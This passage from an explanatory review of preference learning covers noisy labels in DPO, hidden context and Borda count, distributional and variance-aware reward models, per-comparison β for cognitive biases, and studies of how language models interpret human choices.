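Developers have tried many variations on these ideas, which *PORT* (2026) groups into smoothing labels, filtering out doubtful pairs and changing how much each pair counts. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared several of these variations with their own method, which uses the gap that the language model currently assigns to each pair. The method reinforces the label if the gap strongly agrees with it, trains towards the opposite label if the gap strongly disagrees, and gives more weight to treating the pair as a tie if the evidence is weak either way.

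In one test, they reversed 30 percent of the training labels for a small model, and a reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Their method won 62 percent of the comparisons. ROPO, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering, won 57 percent, and Cao and colleagues' method won 39 percent. The test set had only 80 questions, so the lead over ROPO amounts to four questions.

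The benefit varied between datasets. On Nectar, a larger model trained with Cho and colleagues' method did no better than one trained with DPO when both used the original labels. When 30 percent of the labels in both training sets were reversed, it beat the DPO model 72 percent of the time. On UltraFeedback, their method won about 61 percent of comparisons with DPO even without added errors. The comparison also includes a method called rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues use that name for the corrected loss, but Cho and colleagues cite a paper about controlling answer length for it, so the rDPO results may not apply to the corrected loss.

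*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Its robust methods did better than DPO at the higher of two levels of added label noise, but slightly worse at the lower level.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their corrected loss on a task with a known reward. A language model continued the openings of film reviews, and a program scored how positive the results were, on a scale where 1 was best. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and reversed 40 percent of the labels.

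| Training method | Ordinary loss, correct labels | Ordinary loss, 40% reversed | Smoothed loss, 40% reversed | Corrected loss, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best with both training methods, while smoothing helped only with a separate reward model. On a dataset of real human comparisons, with ε set to 0.1, the corrected loss also beat DPO, and smoothing did worse than DPO.

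The tests that add errors by reversing labels favour methods designed for that kind of error. Real raters probably make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and many raters may make the same mistake, such as preferring an answer because it is long or sounds confident. All three losses assume that ε is below one half, so none of them can correct a mistake that most raters make.

### When the reason for a judgment is missing

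A label the rater intended can also look like an error. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't among the reward model's inputs. It may be the rater's identity, her instructions or a passing error in judgment. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms those who need the grant.

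Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when choices depend on any hidden context, such as which rater made them, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. This voting rule, called *Borda count*, can rank an answer first when most people prefer a different one. The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a small penalty on large scores.

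Suppose 60 percent of a chatbot's users are eligible for a grant. Each user can receive a guide to applying for it, general advice about saving, or a one-line reply, and always picks the answer worth more to them.

| Answer | Value to eligible users | Value to other users | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant guide | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Saving advice | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 70% |
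| One-line reply | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The grant guide has the highest average value and beats each of the other answers 60 percent of the time. The saving advice still gets the highest fitted score, because it beats the one-line reply every time. The fitted model predicts that the saving advice will beat the guide 58 percent of the time, but it wins only 40 percent. The eligible users have a reason to lie, because the guide would get the highest score if they ranked the saving advice last. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is a known property of Borda count.

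They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. In their model people make no random errors, so the comparisons don't show how strong anyone's preferences are. The fitted ranking does match the average values when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, as in Thurstone's simplest model. The grant example violates this condition because eligibility changes the value of the guide far more than the value of the saving advice.

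### The jailbreak experiment

To study hidden context in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion the rater used for each comparison.

The researchers then tested whether reward models gave higher scores to harmful or safe answers when the prompts were *jailbreaks*, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For harmless prompts, they measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer that raters found more helpful.

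| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. If raters judging helpfulness would like an answer and raters judging harm would dislike it, the range should be wide. Ranking answers by a low percentile penalizes those with this kind of disagreement. For example, with normal distributions, a harmful answer with an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 1st percentile of −2.7. A safe answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation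 of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of −0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower average.

This caution reduced the preference for harmful answers by more than half. Predicting a range did not help by itself, since ranking answers by the average produced more harmful choices than the ordinary model did. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot trained with them would give a harmful answer.

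### Learning a variance for each answer

If raters split 60 to 40 over a pair, a Bradley–Terry model gives it the same gap whether everyone finds the answers nearly equal or two groups disagree sharply. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to distinguish these cases by giving each answer an average score r and a standard deviation s. The probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is then

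Φ((r₁ − r₂) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because their scale is as arbitrary as that of the scores in the Boltzmann model. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two *anchors*, which are labels that indicate whether each answer's value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that exceeds 0 in 84 percent of cases and 1 in 50 percent has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that exceeds 0 in only 69 percent of cases and 1 in 50 percent has the same average but a standard deviation of 2.

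Fixing the scale can't be the whole reason anchors help in practice, because rescaling everything or adding a constant doesn't change which answer has the highest average or the highest 1st percentile. A more serious problem is that when raters compare only two answers to each prompt, the share that prefers one of them is a single number, which can't determine how much of the variation belongs to each answer.

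In the experiments, the anchors came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. Using data from MultiPref, Fang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7 percent, the variance model without anchors scored 73.2 percent, and versions with anchors scored from 78.4 to 82.1 percent. The results were less clear on another test, PPE-P, where the version anchored by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2 percent and Bradley–Terry scored 59.3 percent.

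Only the anchored models received another AI system's score for each answer, so some of their improvement may come from copying a good judge. These scores also don't measure how much people disagree about an answer. To find out whether the learned variance describes human disagreement, researchers would need anchor labels from many people for the same answers.

### A separate β for each comparison

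Hidden context includes circumstances that lead people into predictable mistakes. For example, after reading that Linda studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues reduce the influence of such judgments by setting β separately for each comparison.

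A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls when D passes it. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.2 then has a β of 0.998, and a choice with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002, so the formula works almost like a switch.

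β sets the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve and also acts roughly as a weight on each label. A label's pull on the fitted gap Δ is β ÷ (1 + exp(βΔ)). At a gap of zero this is β/2, so a label with β = 0.1 has a tenth of the pull of an ordinary label (β = 1). At a gap of 5 in the label's favour, its pull is 0.038, while an ordinary label with a weight of 0.1 has a pull of only 0.0007. A label with a low β can therefore keep widening a gap that is already large. With β = 0.002, the pull is so weak that the method almost discards the label.

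The method also lets β depend on which answer the person chose. It is therefore no longer a choice model in the usual sense, because the probabilities of the two choices need not add up to 1. Suppose the unbiased answer is better by 2, and β is 1 if the person chooses it and 0.002 if they choose the biased one. The two choices then have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50. But the method needs this dependence to work well. In a smaller experiment, 9 percent of answers were correct when β depended on the situation alone, compared with 55 percent when it depended on the chosen answer.

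The larger experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 cognitive biases. Each question had an unbiased answer and a biased one. The researchers created the training labels without human raters, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the unbiased one.

| Language model | Chose the unbiased answer |
|---|---|
| Before training on these labels | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed β | about 1.7% |
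| Trained with a separate β for each comparison | 67.6% |

The low score with a fixed β was predictable, because the labels favoured the biased answer by three to one. But the new method also scored higher with equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, at 82.7 percent compared with 47.9 percent for a fixed β. With five biased labels to one unbiased, the new method scored 53.5 percent and a fixed β scored 1.8 percent.

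The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The new method improved on a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognized with less than 55 percent accuracy. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse the judge's classifications when they were systematically backwards. They compared the method with fixed and random values of β, but not with deleting the labels that the judge classified as biased, so it is unclear whether adjusting β adds anything beyond the judge's classifications.

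Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism. They defend the method by limiting it to situations in which psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. This defence is strong for the Linda problem, where one answer is logically correct, but weaker for other biases in their data. Someone who finishes a failing project may be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, or may value keeping commitments. The judge has to decide which, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

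### How language models interpret choices

A language model that evaluates human choices also needs assumptions about how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared several models' predictions with a large dataset of people's choices between gambles. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payout more consistently than people actually did, which is similar to setting β too high when inferring values from choices.

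Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer people's preferences from their choices, using an earlier experiment with human judges. The models' inferences agreed closely with the judges'. Both tend to expect others to be rational, however, so both may be wrong about what the chooser prefers.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models attribute a person's choices to underlying values or to surface features such as writing style. In one example, a model saw a user repeatedly choose a formally worded option that avoided harm over an informally worded one that promoted justice. It then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal option that avoided harm or a formal one that promoted justice. On average, the nine models tested predicted the option that matched the user's underlying value 30% of the time, below the 50% expected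 from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The earlier choices could not show whether the user cared about value or style, because the two always appeared together. Under a Boltzmann model, only the sum of the two weights affects the likelihood, so a user who cares only about avoiding harm would make the same choices as one who cares only about formal wording. The rate of 0.30 therefore reflects the models' prior assumptions, which favoured style. A developer could correct this with examples in which value and style conflict, but would first have to notice that the two go together in the data. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for models from late 2026.
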